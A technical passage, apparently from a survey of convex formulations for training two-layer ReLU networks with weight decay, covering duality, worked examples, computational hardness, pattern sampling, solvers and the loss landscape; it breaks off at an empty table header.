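maximise z·y − ½|z|² subject to |z·(Xu)_+| ≤ β for every u of length 1.

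The dual problem has only n unknowns but infinitely many constraints, one for each direction u. It maximizes z·y − ½|z|², which equals ½|y|² − ½|y − z|², so its solution is the point z closest to y that satisfies the constraints.

The best lower bound equals the optimal value of the convex program. To prove this, let ŷ be the outputs of a solution to that program and take z = y − ŷ, the list of its errors.

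First, this z satisfies the constraints. Suppose some unit vector u in cone i had z·D_iXu > β. Adding εu to v_i, for a small ε > 0, would lower the training loss by about ε z·D_iXu and raise the penalty by at most εβ, so the solution would not be optimal. The same argument with w_i rules out values below −β.

Second, the values match. If we multiply all the blocks of the solution by 1 + t, the slope of the program's value at t = 0 must be zero, which gives z·ŷ = β Σ_i (|v_i| + |w_i|). The value of the program is therefore

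½|z|² + z·ŷ = ½|z|² + z·(y − z) = z·y − ½|z|²,

which is the dual value at z.

A network with m ≥ m* neurons attains the convex optimum, so its global minimum also equals the dual value. The dual value is still a lower bound for narrower networks, but they cannot reach it.

When z is the list of errors, the dual constraint also means that no additional neuron can help. A new neuron with direction u reduces the training loss at a rate of |z·(Xu)_+| per unit of length and adds β per unit to the penalty, so it helps only if |z·(Xu)_+| exceeds β. Apart from a factor of 2 that comes from the different loss, the constraint is the condition in Chizat and Bach's theorem that h be nonnegative everywhere.

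Pilanci and Ergen start their proof from the dual problem, which has infinitely many constraints. They split these by activation pattern, which leaves a finite number of convex constraints, and then take the dual of the resulting problem to get the convex program. Their argument needs β > 0 so that z = 0 satisfies every constraint strictly.

### Three examples, worked through

Wang and colleagues give a case small enough to solve by hand. The inputs are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the targets are 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1. A neuron with input weights (a, b) computes a, b and a + b on the three examples before the ReLU. Only six of the eight on/off patterns can occur, because a neuron that is on for both (1,0) and (0,1) is also on for their sum (1,1), and a neuron that is off for both is also off for (1,1).

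The last column of the table gives the lowest objective a single neuron with the given pattern can reach. A value of 0.500 means the best choice is to set the neuron to zero, which leaves a loss of half the squared target.

| Pattern | On for | Condition on (a, b) | Lowest objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | none | a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | 0.500 |
| D₂ | (0,1) | b ≥ 0, a + b ≤ 0 | 0.500 |
| D₃ | (0,1) and (1,1) | a ≤ 0, a + b ≥ 0 | 0.500 |
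| D₄ | (1,0) | a ≥ 0, a + b ≤ 0 | 0.131 |
| D₅ | (1,0) and (1,1) | b ≤ 0, a + b ≥ 0 | 0.129 |
| D₆ | all three | a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | 0.298 |

The best pattern is D₅. With a positive output weight and combined vector v₅ = (a, b), the outputs are a, 0 and a + b, and the objective is

½(1 − a)² + ½(a + b)² + 0.1√(a² + b²).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives v₅ ≈ (0.859, −0.791), which has length 1.167. Wang and colleagues report the same block, rounded to (0.86, −0.79), as the only non-zero one in the solution of the full program. The objective is 0.129, the sum of 0.0100 for the error on the first example, 0.0023 for the error on the third and 0.1167 for the penalty.

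The vector (1, −1) would fit all three examples exactly, but its length is √2, so its objective is 0.141. The optimum is shorter and tilts slightly towards (1, 0). This tilt produces more output on the first example per unit of length, but also a small unwanted output of 0.068 on the third.

To build the network, we divide v₅ by 1.080, the square root of its length, which gives the input weights (0.795, −0.732). The output weight is also 1.080. The outputs are 0.859, 0 and 0.068, and the weight-decay penalty is 0.05 × (1.167 + 1.167) = 0.117, as in the program.

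The dual problem confirms that no other network does better, including networks that combine several patterns. The errors are z = (0.141, 0, −0.068), and the constraint requires that

0.141 max(a, 0) − 0.068 max(a + b, 0)

lie between −0.1 and 0.1 for every (a, b) of length 1. In the cone of D₅ its largest value is exactly 0.1, in the direction of v₅. In the cone of D₄ it comes very close, at 0.0999, and elsewhere it stays between −0.068 and 0.074. So z satisfies all the constraints. Its dual value is

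z·y − ½|z|² = 0.1413 − 0.0123 = 0.129,

which equals the primal value. The critical width is therefore 1, well below the general bound of n = 3.

Without the cone constraints, the block for D₄ could be (0.9, 0), which would give an output of 0.9 on the first example and 0 on the others. The program's value would be only 0.095, which no ReLU network can achieve, because a neuron with weights (0.9, 0) is also on for (1,1). The relaxed program describes a gated ReLU network, in which a separate, fixed vector determines when each neuron is on. Mishkin and colleagues use this easier problem to approximate the original one. They proved that without weight decay, dropping the constraints does not change the minimum if the program leaves out patterns whose cones are too thin to contain a ball. With weight decay, the relaxed value can be lower, as in this example.

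A wider network has infinitely many global minima on these data. Each splits the one neuron into parts with input weights √γ_j u and output weights √γ_j α, where the γ_j are nonnegative and sum to 1. Wang and colleagues trained a five-neuron network by gradient descent in two runs, and in both, all the neurons ended up on the line from zero to v₅, with the right total length.

### Earlier convex formulations

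Convex formulations of two-layer networks existed long before 2020, but they needed infinitely many neurons and therefore infinitely many variables. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors showed in 2006 that training becomes convex if the network contains every possible neuron and only the output weights vary. Their algorithm adds one neuron at a time. Ergen and Pilanci note that it can find the global minimum on small data sets but does not scale to high dimensions. Francis Bach studied networks of this kind in 2017 without giving a tractable algorithm.

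Choosing the next neuron requires finding the direction u that maximises |z·(Xu)_+|. This search is not convex, and Pilanci and Ergen point out that no efficient algorithm for it is known. They avoided this problem by splitting the search by activation pattern. Within the cone of directions that share a pattern, z·D_iXu is linear in u, so maximising it over vectors of length at most 1 is a convex problem, and there are only finitely many cones. In the three-example problem, the infinitely many directions fall into six sectors of the plane. The amount of computation depends on the number of patterns P, which can be enormous for high-dimensional data.

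Another exact convex program does not list patterns. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever, 2024) splits the list Xu for each neuron into its positive and negative parts, which are both nonnegative and have an inner product of zero. It then stacks the two parts and the neuron's weights into one vector, multiplies this vector by its own transpose to get a matrix, and adds up the matrices of all the neurons. The network's outputs and the weight-decay penalty are both linear in the resulting matrix Λ, so the objective is convex in it.

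For 1,000 examples with 1,000 input dimensions and one output, Λ has 3,001 rows and columns, whatever the number of patterns or neurons. However, one block of Λ must be completely positive, meaning it is a sum of matrices qqᵀ for vectors q that have no negative entries. The set of such matrices is convex, but optimising over it is NP-hard. Prakhya and colleagues therefore solve a relaxed version, which takes polynomial time but whose optimal value may be lower than the true minimum.

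Prakhya and colleagues' exact program also has a finite critical width, but their general bound on it is much larger than the one from the pruning argument. In the example above, their bound is 2n² + n − 1, or about two million neurons, compared with 1,000. Both are upper bounds on the width a network needs, so they do not conflict.

### The same minimum by a different path

The equivalence covers only the lowest value and the weights that attain it. Gradient descent on the network's weights follows a different path from a solver working on the blocks v_i and w_i, and may end at a different point.

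The one-neuron example makes the difference explicit. With u = α = s, the block is v = s², and gradient flow on the network's weights gives

v′ = 2v(1 − 2v),

whereas gradient flow on the convex objective gives

v′ = 1 − 2v.

The convex flow and the network both stop at v = ½, but the network's speed has an extra factor of 2v, so it moves slowly when v is near zero. From v = 10⁻⁶, the convex flow reaches v = ¼ in 0.35 units of time, while the network takes 6.6. From exactly v = 0, the network never moves, but the convex flow starts moving immediately because the convex objective has slope −1 there.

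With several patterns, the convex program has a block for each one, including patterns that none of the network's neurons have, and a solver can increase any block from zero. Gradient descent can use a new pattern only if a neuron turns until it has that pattern, and this can affect where training ends. On Wang and colleagues' three examples, a quarter of all starting directions have a and b both negative. If a one-neuron network starts there, its neuron never switches on and the objective ends at 0.5, although one neuron is enough to reach 0.129.

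Early alignment can have the same effect at any width. In the previous section's three-example problem, it left gradient flow at a regularised objective of 0.70, while the convex optimum is at most 0.20.

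## When does the convex solver run in polynomial time?

A standard solver finds the exact optimum of the convex program in polynomial time only if the rank r of the data stays fixed as the number of examples n grows. The running time is exponential in r, which can be as large as the input dimension d. For most data the full program is too large to write down, so researchers solve smaller programs that leave out most activation patterns. The known guarantees for these smaller programs are weak.

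### Counting the patterns

The rank r is the number of linearly independent directions among the inputs. The part of a neuron's weight vector that is perpendicular to all the inputs doesn't affect the outputs, so the exponent in the solver's running time depends on r rather than on the input dimension d.

Each example x_k draws a boundary, x_k·u = 0, through the space of input weights, and the neuron switches on or off for that example when u crosses it. The patterns correspond to the regions that the n boundaries cut out. Let P(n, r) be the largest possible number of regions. A new boundary splits every region it passes through. It passes through as many regions as the other n − 1 boundaries cut out on the new boundary itself, which has one dimension fewer. So

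P(n, r) = P(n − 1, r) + P(n − 1, r − 1),

which leads to the bound that Pilanci and Ergen's cost estimate uses:

P ≤ 2 Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to r − 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The table evaluates it. The program has one vector of d numbers for each pattern and output sign, or 2dP unknowns, and the last column assumes d = r.

| Examples n | Rank r | Patterns, at most | Unknowns |
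|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 800 |
| 300 | 10 | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹ | 10³⁰⁴ |

In the first row, five lines through the origin cut the plane into ten sectors. In the last row, the inputs are linearly independent, so a ReLU neuron can be on or off across the examples in every possible combination. For 300 examples of rank 10, just storing the convex program's unknowns would take about 15 exabytes.

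Interior-point methods, the standard general-purpose solvers for convex programs, do work proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns. Ergen and Pilanci give the resulting cost as at most of order

d³r³(n/r)^(3r).

Doubling the number of examples multiplies this by 64 for r = 2 and by about a billion for r = 10, though the growth is still polynomial.

Convolutional networks are the main case in which r stays small. A 3 × 3 filter takes nine pixels as input, so a data matrix whose rows are the patches of every image has nine columns and rank at most 9, however large the images are. Ergen and Pilanci show that the convex program applies to a two-layer network that averages each filter's output over all K patches of an image. In the running-time formula, nK replaces n.

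The formula is then polynomial in every quantity that normally grows, but the bound is no more practical. A thousand images of 28 × 28 pixels contain 676,000 patches, for which the bound at rank 9 allows about 2 × 10⁴² patterns.

Ergen and Pilanci also cover data that are only approximately low rank. They compute the patterns from the best rank-k approximation of the data and use the original data in the rest of the program. For a network trained on the length of the error vector rather than its square, the objective is at most (1 + σ/β)² times the optimum, where σ is the largest singular value that the approximation discards. Singular values measure how far the data extend in each direction. The factor is close to 1 only if σ is much smaller than β. In their test σ was 1 and β was 0.1, so the guaranteed factor was 121, although the values they measured were much closer to the optimum.

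### What the hardness results rule out

Under standard assumptions, no method can train even a single ReLU neuron without weight decay to the global minimum in time polynomial in both the dimension *d* and the number of examples *n*. Trying every activation pattern takes time of order *n* to a power proportional to *d*, and for one hidden neuron that dependence on *d* is essentially the best possible. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023) survey these results in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*.

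Finding an approximate solution is also hard. Kim and Pilanci (2024) note in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* that, for one neuron, it is NP-hard to get within a certain factor of the lowest error that grows faster than any fixed power of log(nd).

Ergen and Pilanci argue that the exponential dependence on d cannot be improved unless P = NP, citing a hardness theorem for networks with two hidden neurons. Such networks may be much too narrow for the data, whereas the convex program describes networks with at least m* neurons, so the theorem alone does not prove this.

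With weight decay, a short construction shows that width does not remove the difficulty. It starts from any graph, a set of points with edges between some of them, and turns each point into a training example with one coordinate per edge. An edge's coordinate is +1 for one of its endpoints, −1 for the other and 0 for all other points. Every target is 1.

By the dual condition from the previous section, the all-zero network is the global minimum exactly when

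Σ_k max(x_k·u, 0) ≤ β for every u of length 1.

The largest value of the left side is the length of the longest vector we can get by summing a subset of the examples. An edge with both ends in the subset contributes +1 and −1 to the sum, which cancel, while an edge with one end in the subset contributes a single ±1. The squared length is therefore the number of edges between the subset and the remaining points. Finding the subset that maximizes this number is the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard.

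For a triangle, the largest cut has two edges, so the best network is zero exactly when β ≥ √2. A polynomial-time method that found the global minimum of the regularised objective for all data would solve MAX-CUT for every graph, whatever the width of the network. This does not conflict with the polynomial running time for fixed r, because the rank in this construction grows with the number of points. Kim and Pilanci credit a 2023 paper by Wang and Pilanci with studying the general link between ReLU training and MAX-CUT.

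### Why more neurons can make the problem easier

Brand and colleagues also list a result that training is intractable even when the input dimension is fixed. This doesn't contradict the convex program's polynomial running time, because the hard instances limit the network's width. The network has too few neurons to fit all the examples, so the solver must choose which neurons to include. The convex program has no limit on neurons. It can use every activation pattern at once, with a penalty on the length of each pattern's weight vector, and the pruning argument then shows that n neurons are enough. For 100 examples in the plane, the program has the same 800 unknowns whether the network has 100 neurons or a million.

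Reaching zero training loss without weight decay is even easier. If the network has at least n neurons and no two inputs are parallel, the argument about spurious valleys reduces finding the output weights to solving n linear equations.

Brand and colleagues give another example of the same effect. Their algorithm minimises the squared training loss, without weight decay, for networks of constant size, including deep ones, in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. Rescaling then turns every weight after the first layer into +1 or −1. The algorithm tries every combination of these signs and, layer by layer, every activation pattern that is possible for each neuron given the patterns in earlier layers. Once the signs and patterns are fixed, the network is linear in the remaining weights, and a convex quadratic program finds the best ones.

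If a neuron feeds several others, it can be replaced with one copy for each outgoing connection. The larger network has the same depth and can compute everything the original could, and the algorithm applies to it. But with d inputs and w other neurons, the running time is n to a power of order d·w·2ʷ. For two inputs and three neurons, d·w·2ʷ is 48.

### Sampling patterns

For practical use, Pilanci and Ergen proposed drawing random weight vectors, recording the activation pattern of each one, and solving the program with only those patterns. Omitting a pattern forces its two blocks to zero, so the value of this sampled convex program is never below the convex optimum. If a trained network has enough neurons to match the sampled solution but its objective is above the sampled value, it has missed its global minimum. A network that reaches the sampled value may still be far from the optimum.

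Mishkin and colleagues proved that the sampled program is exact if it contains all the patterns of some optimal network and the network has at least as many neurons as the program's solution has non-zero blocks. In one experiment, they combined 100 random patterns with every pattern that SGD had passed through. The program could then represent the trained network, so its optimum could not be worse than that network.

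A pattern's chance of being drawn is the share of directions that its cone covers. If the narrowest cone covers a share θ, Ergen and Pilanci's theorem implies that log(P/ε)/θ draws find all P patterns with probability at least 1 − ε. For five inputs in the plane whose boundaries are equally spaced, each of the ten sectors covers 1/10 of the directions, and 70 draws suffice for a 99% chance of finding every pattern. If two of the boundaries are only one degree apart, the bound rises to about 2,500 draws. Finding all P patterns always takes at least P draws, so the theorem helps only when P is small.

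The optimum may need very few activation patterns. In the earlier example with inputs (−1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 2), targets 1, 0 and 1, and β = 0.1, early alignment left gradient flow at a regularised objective of 0.70, although two neurons pointing along (1, 0) and (−1, 0) reach 0.20. The direction (1, 0) lies on the border between two cones that together cover 14.8% of all directions, and the sampled program needs only one of them. The same is true of (−1, 0). With 20 random patterns, the program lacks one of the two neurons about 8% of the time, and with 50 patterns, less than 0.1% of the time. The program can reach the optimum as long as it contains the right cones, which is not enough for gradient descent from small weights.

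For general data, *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives a probabilistic guarantee. The number of random patterns it requires grows linearly with n and does not depend on the rank. With 1,000 examples and about 40,000 random patterns, we can be 95% confident that another random pattern has at most a 5% chance of lowering the objective. Bai et al. acknowledge that this does not directly bound the distance to the optimum. The guarantee also does not limit how much another pattern could lower the objective, and when P is 10¹⁷, 5% of all directions can contain an enormous number of useful patterns.

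### Dropping the cone constraints

Even a sampled program has n inequalities for every block, which make it slow to solve. Mishkin and colleagues first solve the program without them, which amounts to training a gated ReLU network, and then repair the solution by cone decomposition. This writes each block u_i as a difference v_i − w_i of two vectors in the cone of pattern i. They satisfy the original constraints and give the same outputs as u_i, so the training loss does not change. The penalty stays the same or rises, because |v_i| + |w_i| is at least |u_i|.

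The previous section's example with inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) shows the cost. Without constraints, the block (0.9, 0) for the pattern that is on only for (1,0) gave an objective of 0.095. The cone of that pattern contains the vectors (a, b) with a ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 0, and the shortest decomposition is

(0.9, 0) = (0.9, −0.9) − (0, −0.9).

The repair raises the total length from 0.9 to 2.17 and the objective from 0.095 to 0.222. The repaired network is a valid ReLU network, but its objective is well above the true optimum of 0.129.

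Mishkin and colleagues proved that if the inputs are linearly independent, there is a decomposition that at most doubles the length. Starting from the solution with all patterns, the repaired objective is then at most twice the optimum. With more examples than dimensions, no fixed factor works for all data, because the cones can become narrow. In the plane, splitting a vector perpendicular to the axis of a cone one degree wide multiplies the length by 115. Their general bound is 1 + 2κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of some subset of the examples.

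Without weight decay, the repair doesn't increase the objective, because length isn't penalized. Kim and Pilanci show that for Gaussian inputs, with n/d fixed and d large, the gated program can fit any targets exactly using a number of random patterns proportional to log n.

### Solvers

For the gated program, Mishkin and colleagues use an accelerated proximal gradient method. Each iteration takes a gradient step of size η on the squared error, then shortens every block by ηβ and sets any block shorter than ηβ to zero. This second step handles the penalty exactly and removes useless neurons. The acceleration starts each iteration from a point slightly beyond the current one, in the direction of the last move. The method also adjusts the step size automatically and restarts the acceleration when the momentum points the wrong way.

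To get within ε of the minimum, the method needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/√ε, while an ordinary subgradient method needs a number proportional to 1/ε². For ε = 10⁻⁴, these are 100 and 100 million iterations, ignoring constant factors.

The same paper solves the constrained program with an augmented Lagrangian method. The method replaces each inequality with a penalty for violating it, minimises the resulting objective with the accelerated method, increases the penalty wherever violations remain, and repeats. If a run stops early, the blocks may still lie outside their cones, so the value it gives can be below the true optimum. We can get a value that a network attains by converting the blocks into neurons and evaluating that network's regularised objective.

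Bai and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps separate copies of the unknowns for the squared error, the penalty and the constraints, and gradually makes them equal. With squared error, each update has a formula. The solver updates the first copy by solving a system of linear equations, the second by shrinking its blocks as above, and the third by setting negative entries to zero. The matrix in the linear system never changes, so the solver factorises it once, in time cubic in the number of unknowns, and each later iteration only takes time proportional to the square of that number. An interior-point method has to solve a system with a new matrix at each step.

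ADMM converges to the optimum of whichever program it is given, but that program can be very large. With 1,000 examples in 10 dimensions, the 40,000 patterns in the sampling guarantee give 800,000 unknowns, and the matrix would take about 5 terabytes. Bai and colleagues used far fewer patterns than n in their experiments, so the guarantee does not apply to them. They also describe a method that can use ordinary gradient steps because its program has no constraints, though that program may need to be larger.

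### How much can sampling lose?

Kim and Pilanci proved the strongest bound on the gap between the sampled program's optimal value and the convex optimum. Suppose the inputs have independent standard Gaussian entries, the ratio c = n/d is fixed and at least 1, and d is large enough. If the sampled program has m/2 random patterns, where m is at least m* and at least 320(√c + 1)² log(n/δ), then with high probability its optimal value is at most C√(log 2n) times the convex optimum, where C depends only on c.

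The proof combines two bounds with a repair:

- The optimum over all patterns, even without the cone constraints, is at least about β|y|/√λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. This follows from inserting a multiple of the targets into the dual problem.
- The sampled program without constraints has an optimum of at most √2 β|y|/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of D_iXXᵀD_i over random patterns. Apart from the lengths of the inputs, this average is the matrix H^∞ from the kernel-regime proofs. For Gaussian inputs, λ_max/λ_min is at most 20(√c + 1)².
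- Cone decomposition then turns the solution into a ReLU network. For Gaussian inputs with n/d fixed, the cones are wide enough that the lengths grow by a factor of at most 2 + 200c√(c log 2n).

Both bounds are proportional to β|y|, so the penalty strength and target size cancel in their ratio. The explicit constant also requires that β not be too large compared with the targets.

The numbers are much less encouraging than the formula. For n = d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the condition on m gives

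320 × 4 × log(100,000) ≈ 14,700 neurons,

which is far more than the 1,000 that are enough to attain the optimum. An interior-point method would need on the order of (dm)³, or 3 × 10²¹, operations. The guaranteed factor is

2√20 × 2 × (2 + 200√(log 2,000)) ≈ 9,900.

Almost all of the guaranteed factor comes from the repair, which contributes a factor of 553. With 10,000 examples in the same 1,000 dimensions, the guaranteed factor rises to about 740,000.

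A network that always outputs zero has an objective of 500 if the 1,000 targets are +1 or −1. For these data λ_max is about 4,000, so the first bound puts the optimum at 0.5β or more, and the zero network's objective is at most 1,000/β times the optimum. The zero network therefore satisfies the same guarantee when β is above about 0.1. The theorem is informative for weaker weight decay, because the sampled value shrinks in proportion to β. At β = 0.001, the bounds place it below about 2.5.

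These constants come from worst-case steps in the proof, and sampled programs do far better in practice than the constants suggest. In Kim and Pilanci's example with 300 inputs in 10 dimensions, about 30 sampled patterns were enough to optimise the objective well. The theorem shows that the loss from sampling grows only like √(log n) for random data, even though the number of patterns is exponential in d. It does not cover images or other structured data, and it does not conflict with the MAX-CUT construction, whose inputs are far from Gaussian. Kim and Pilanci use the same argument to derive a companion guarantee for gradient descent.

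### Networks with fewer patterns, or none

In *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, Bartan and Pilanci also get a polynomial running time, by replacing the ReLU with a polynomial of degree two, such as σ(t) = t². A neuron then contributes α(x·u)², which is linear in the matrix αuuᵀ. Adding up these matrices over all neurons gives a d × d matrix that determines the network's output, so there are no activation patterns to count. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices whose eigenvalues must not be negative. Bartan and Pilanci proved that this program is exact for networks above a critical width and can be solved in time polynomial in n, d and m for all data.

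This works only with a different penalty. With ordinary weight decay, the problem is NP-hard for every width. If we fix a neuron's strength t = |α||u|² and split it between the two layers to minimise the weight decay penalty |u|² + α², the minimum is proportional to t^(2/3), which is not convex. With the penalty |u|³ + |α|³, the minimum is 1.89t, which is linear. Bartan and Pilanci use this cubic penalty for the activation t². For other polynomials of degree two, they fix each u_j at length 1 and penalise |α_j|. For ReLU neurons, the smallest weight decay penalty is already proportional to |α||u|, so the convex reformulation works with ordinary weight decay.

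Making the neurons sparse reduces the number of activation patterns while keeping the ReLU. If each neuron reads only two of 100 inputs, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and on 1,000 examples each pair allows at most 2,000 patterns. The total is at most about 10 million, compared with up to 10¹³⁹ for neurons that read all 100 inputs.

*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) uses this to recover the sparse network that generated the targets. The method, iterative hard thresholding, takes a gradient step on the squared error in the gated formulation and then keeps only the largest weights. Its memory use therefore grows with the number of non-zero weights. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci proved that for Gaussian inputs it recovers the original weights with high probability.

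The proof assumes that all the patterns are available, whereas the experiments sample them. It covers targets that the network can fit exactly, without weight decay. It also needs a lot of data, because its main condition requires the number of non-zero weights to be well below the fourth root of n. For a network with ten non-zero weights of equal size, two per neuron, the published bounds become useful only with about a billion examples.

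## What does the convex view predict about where gradient descent stops?

With weight decay, gradient descent can converge only to a network that is the best one for the activation patterns of its own neurons. In their 2020 paper on the convex landscape, Wang and colleagues proved that every stationary point of the regularised objective is a global optimum of a sampled convex program that contains only those patterns. If a network converges to a loss above the convex optimum, it therefore lacks a pattern that the optimum requires. The theorem holds at every width, but it does not predict which patterns the neurons will have when training ends.

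### Why a stationary network is the best for its patterns

Let z = y − ŷ be the list of errors and D_j the activation pattern of neuron j. At a stationary point, the slopes of the regularised objective with respect to α_j and u_j are zero, which gives

βα_j = z·(Xu_j)_+ and βu_j = α_j XᵀD_j z.

The vector XᵀD_j z is the sum of the inputs that activate the neuron, each multiplied by its error. If we multiply the first equation by α_j and take the inner product of the second with u_j, the right-hand sides are equal, so |u_j| = |α_j|. For every non-zero neuron, XᵀD_j z therefore has length exactly β, and u_j points in the same direction if α_j is positive and in the opposite direction if α_j is negative.

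All neurons share the same errors, so a neuron's direction depends only on its pattern and its output sign. Two neurons with the same pattern and sign therefore point the same way, and we can merge them without changing the objective.

The same equations show that the network is optimal for its patterns. Let R be the total length of its neurons, and take any other choice of blocks with the same patterns, with outputs ŷ′ and total length R′. Squared error is convex, so

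½|y − ŷ′|² ≥ ½|z|² − z·ŷ′ + z·ŷ.

Because every XᵀD_j z has length β, z·ŷ′ is at most βR′, while z·ŷ equals βR. The loss can therefore fall by at most β(R′ − R), which is how much the penalty rises.

A neuron can also stop with x_k·u_j exactly zero for some example, where the ordinary gradient may not exist. Wang and colleagues cover this case with three-valued patterns, which record whether x_k·u is positive, zero or negative. The sampled program then keeps that product at zero for the example. Without this restriction the theorem would fail, because a Clarke stationary point can have lower values on both sides, as 0 does for −|x|.

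Ergen and Pilanci state a similar theorem for leaky ReLU and absolute value activations. Without weight decay, the equations give XᵀD_j z = 0 for every neuron with a non-zero output weight. If all the output weights are non-zero, the network still has the lowest training loss for its patterns, but the equations no longer fix the neurons' directions.

### Networks that lack a pattern

On a problem with inputs (−1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 2), targets 1, 0 and 1, and β = 0.1, gradient descent from small starting weights leaves every surviving neuron on for all three examples. The regularised objective ends at 0.70, the best value for the all-on pattern. The full convex optimum is 0.193, and it needs one neuron that is off for the first example and another that is off for the third.

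The errors of the stuck network are 0.342, −0.658 and 0.342. A new neuron pointing along (1, 0) would produce output only on the third example. As its length grew from zero, the loss would initially fall at a rate of 2 × 0.342 = 0.683 per unit of length (this problem's loss has no factor ½), while the penalty would rise at a rate of 0.1. But no neuron points that way, and gradient descent does not turn the existing ones.

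With orthogonal inputs, the activation pattern that an optimal network needs can be rare at initialization. Suppose there are n orthogonal inputs of length 1, all with target 1. Neurons produce given outputs with the least total length when they all point the same way, so every neuron in an optimal network is on for all n examples. A random neuron has this pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Under gradient flow, a neuron that is off for an example can never switch on for it, because the other inputs are orthogonal to that example and weight decay only shrinks x_k·u towards zero. Training therefore ends above the optimum unless some neuron starts on for all n examples. A network needs width of order 2ⁿ to be likely to contain such a neuron, which matches the width in Boursier and colleagues' theorem.

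In this example, neurons that are each on for half the training examples need about √2 times the optimal total length to produce the same outputs. If β is small, so that the penalty makes up most of the objective, the best such network has an objective about 41% above the optimum.

The theorem also limits where training can stop. With squared error, each sampled program has a unique optimal value and unique optimal errors, so two runs that end with the same patterns have the same objective and the same outputs on the training data. There are finitely many sets of patterns, so the objective has finitely many stationary values. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, used this argument to show that, across all stationary networks, neurons point in only finitely many directions.

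### Gradient descent as an active-set method

An active-set method solves a program with too many unknowns by starting with only a few of them. It solves the small program, adds an excluded unknown that would improve the result, and repeats until none would. Ergen and Pilanci describe gradient descent as a local version of this method. The active blocks are the patterns that the neurons currently have, and a pattern enters or leaves when a neuron crosses the boundary of an example.

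This works well on Wang and colleagues' three examples, with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), targets 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1. Suppose one neuron starts with a positive output weight and is on only for (1, 0). The error on that example turns the neuron towards (1, 0) until it also switches on for (1, 1). This gives it the activation pattern required for the optimum, and gradient descent converges to the optimal value of 0.129.

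However, a neuron can move only into a neighbouring pattern, and only if the gradient carries it to the boundary. In the problem where training stops at 0.70, all the surviving neurons settle in the middle of the all-on cone, far from any boundary. An active-set solver would check the excluded patterns, find the direction (1, 0) and add a neuron there. We could do the same for a trained network by inserting a tiny neuron in any direction u with |z·(Xu)_+| > β and resuming gradient descent, which would then end at a lower objective. The difficulty is finding such a direction, as in the earlier convex formulations.

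### No spurious valleys, but still spurious minima

A local minimum at which some neuron has only zero weights is always a global minimum. Giving that neuron small weights in any direction cannot lower the objective, so the errors satisfy the constraints of the dual problem and the network reaches the convex optimum.

The run that ends at 0.70 therefore approaches a saddle point if some of its neurons are off for all three examples, because weight decay shrinks those neurons to zero. The run could escape the saddle point if those neurons pointed in the direction (1, 0), but neurons that are off for every example never change direction.

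Wang and colleagues used idle neurons to prove that the regularised objective has no spurious valley if m ≥ n + 1 + m*, where m* is the critical width. Their path from any network to a global minimum has three parts:

- Rescale each neuron until its input and output weights have equal length, which lowers the penalty.
- Shift weight among the neurons, without changing the outputs or the penalty, until at most n + 1 of them are non-zero. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that this is possible.
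- Build an optimal network in m* of the idle neurons. Multiply its weights by √t and those of the old neurons by √(1 − t), and raise t from 0 to 1.

In the last part of the path, the outputs and the penalty are weighted averages of their old and new values. The objective is therefore convex in t, and because it is lowest at t = 1, it never rises. For the problem where gradient descent stops at 0.70, n = 3 and m* = 2, so six neurons are enough. The objective falls from 0.70 to 0.31 at the halfway point and to 0.19 at the end.

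Without weight decay, n neurons are enough to rule out spurious valleys. With weight decay, Kim and colleagues used earlier work by Haeffele and Vidal to lower the requirement to n + 1, and showed that any network can reach any chosen global minimum by a path along which the loss never increases.

They also cite Haeffele and Vidal for the claim that every local minimum is global at this width, but the claim fails for some local minima with no idle neuron. In the same problem, suppose that all m neurons have positive output weights, point along (0, 1) and together attain an objective of 0.70. After any small change they are still active on all three examples, so the objective cannot go below 0.70, and this is a spurious local minimum for every m. A path to a lower objective exists, but as in the case without weight decay, it starts with moves that leave the objective unchanged, which gradient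 descent does not make.

Wang and colleagues wrote that the success of SGD at these widths may be an open problem, but that "it is reasonable to expect SGD to behave better". This expectation fails for orthogonal inputs. With 1,000 examples, 1,001 neurons are enough to rule out spurious valleys, but gradient flow on the example above needs a neuron with a pattern that only one start in 10³⁰¹ has. A proof that gradient descent succeeds would have to show that training brings neurons into the needed patterns, which depends on the data and the starting weights as well as the width.

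Counting the regions that contain bad minima also does not show where gradient descent stops. Each combination of activation patterns for the m neurons defines a region of the weight space. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay*, by Boursier and colleagues, sampled such regions, solved a convex problem in each one, and checked whether it contained a global minimum or a worse stationary point. It also proved that if the network is wide enough, almost all regions contain no spurious minimum. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) points out that this does not mean almost all local minima are global. Gradient descent also does not choose regions at random, since early alignment can carry neurons into the few bad ones.

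### The staircase of global minima

Kim and colleagues also showed that the set of global minima changes at certain widths, a pattern they call the staircase of connectivity. Let M* be the largest number of neurons in an optimal network whose neurons have linearly independent lists of outputs on the training examples, so that the pruning argument cannot remove any of them.

The example has two training points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1, a bias term and β = 0.1. One optimal network has a single neuron that outputs 0.95 everywhere. Another has two neurons, each active at one point and half the length of the single neuron. Both networks output 0.95 at the two points and have a regularised objective of 0.0975, so m* = 1 and M* = 2.

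| Width | Global minima in general | In the example |
|---|---|---|
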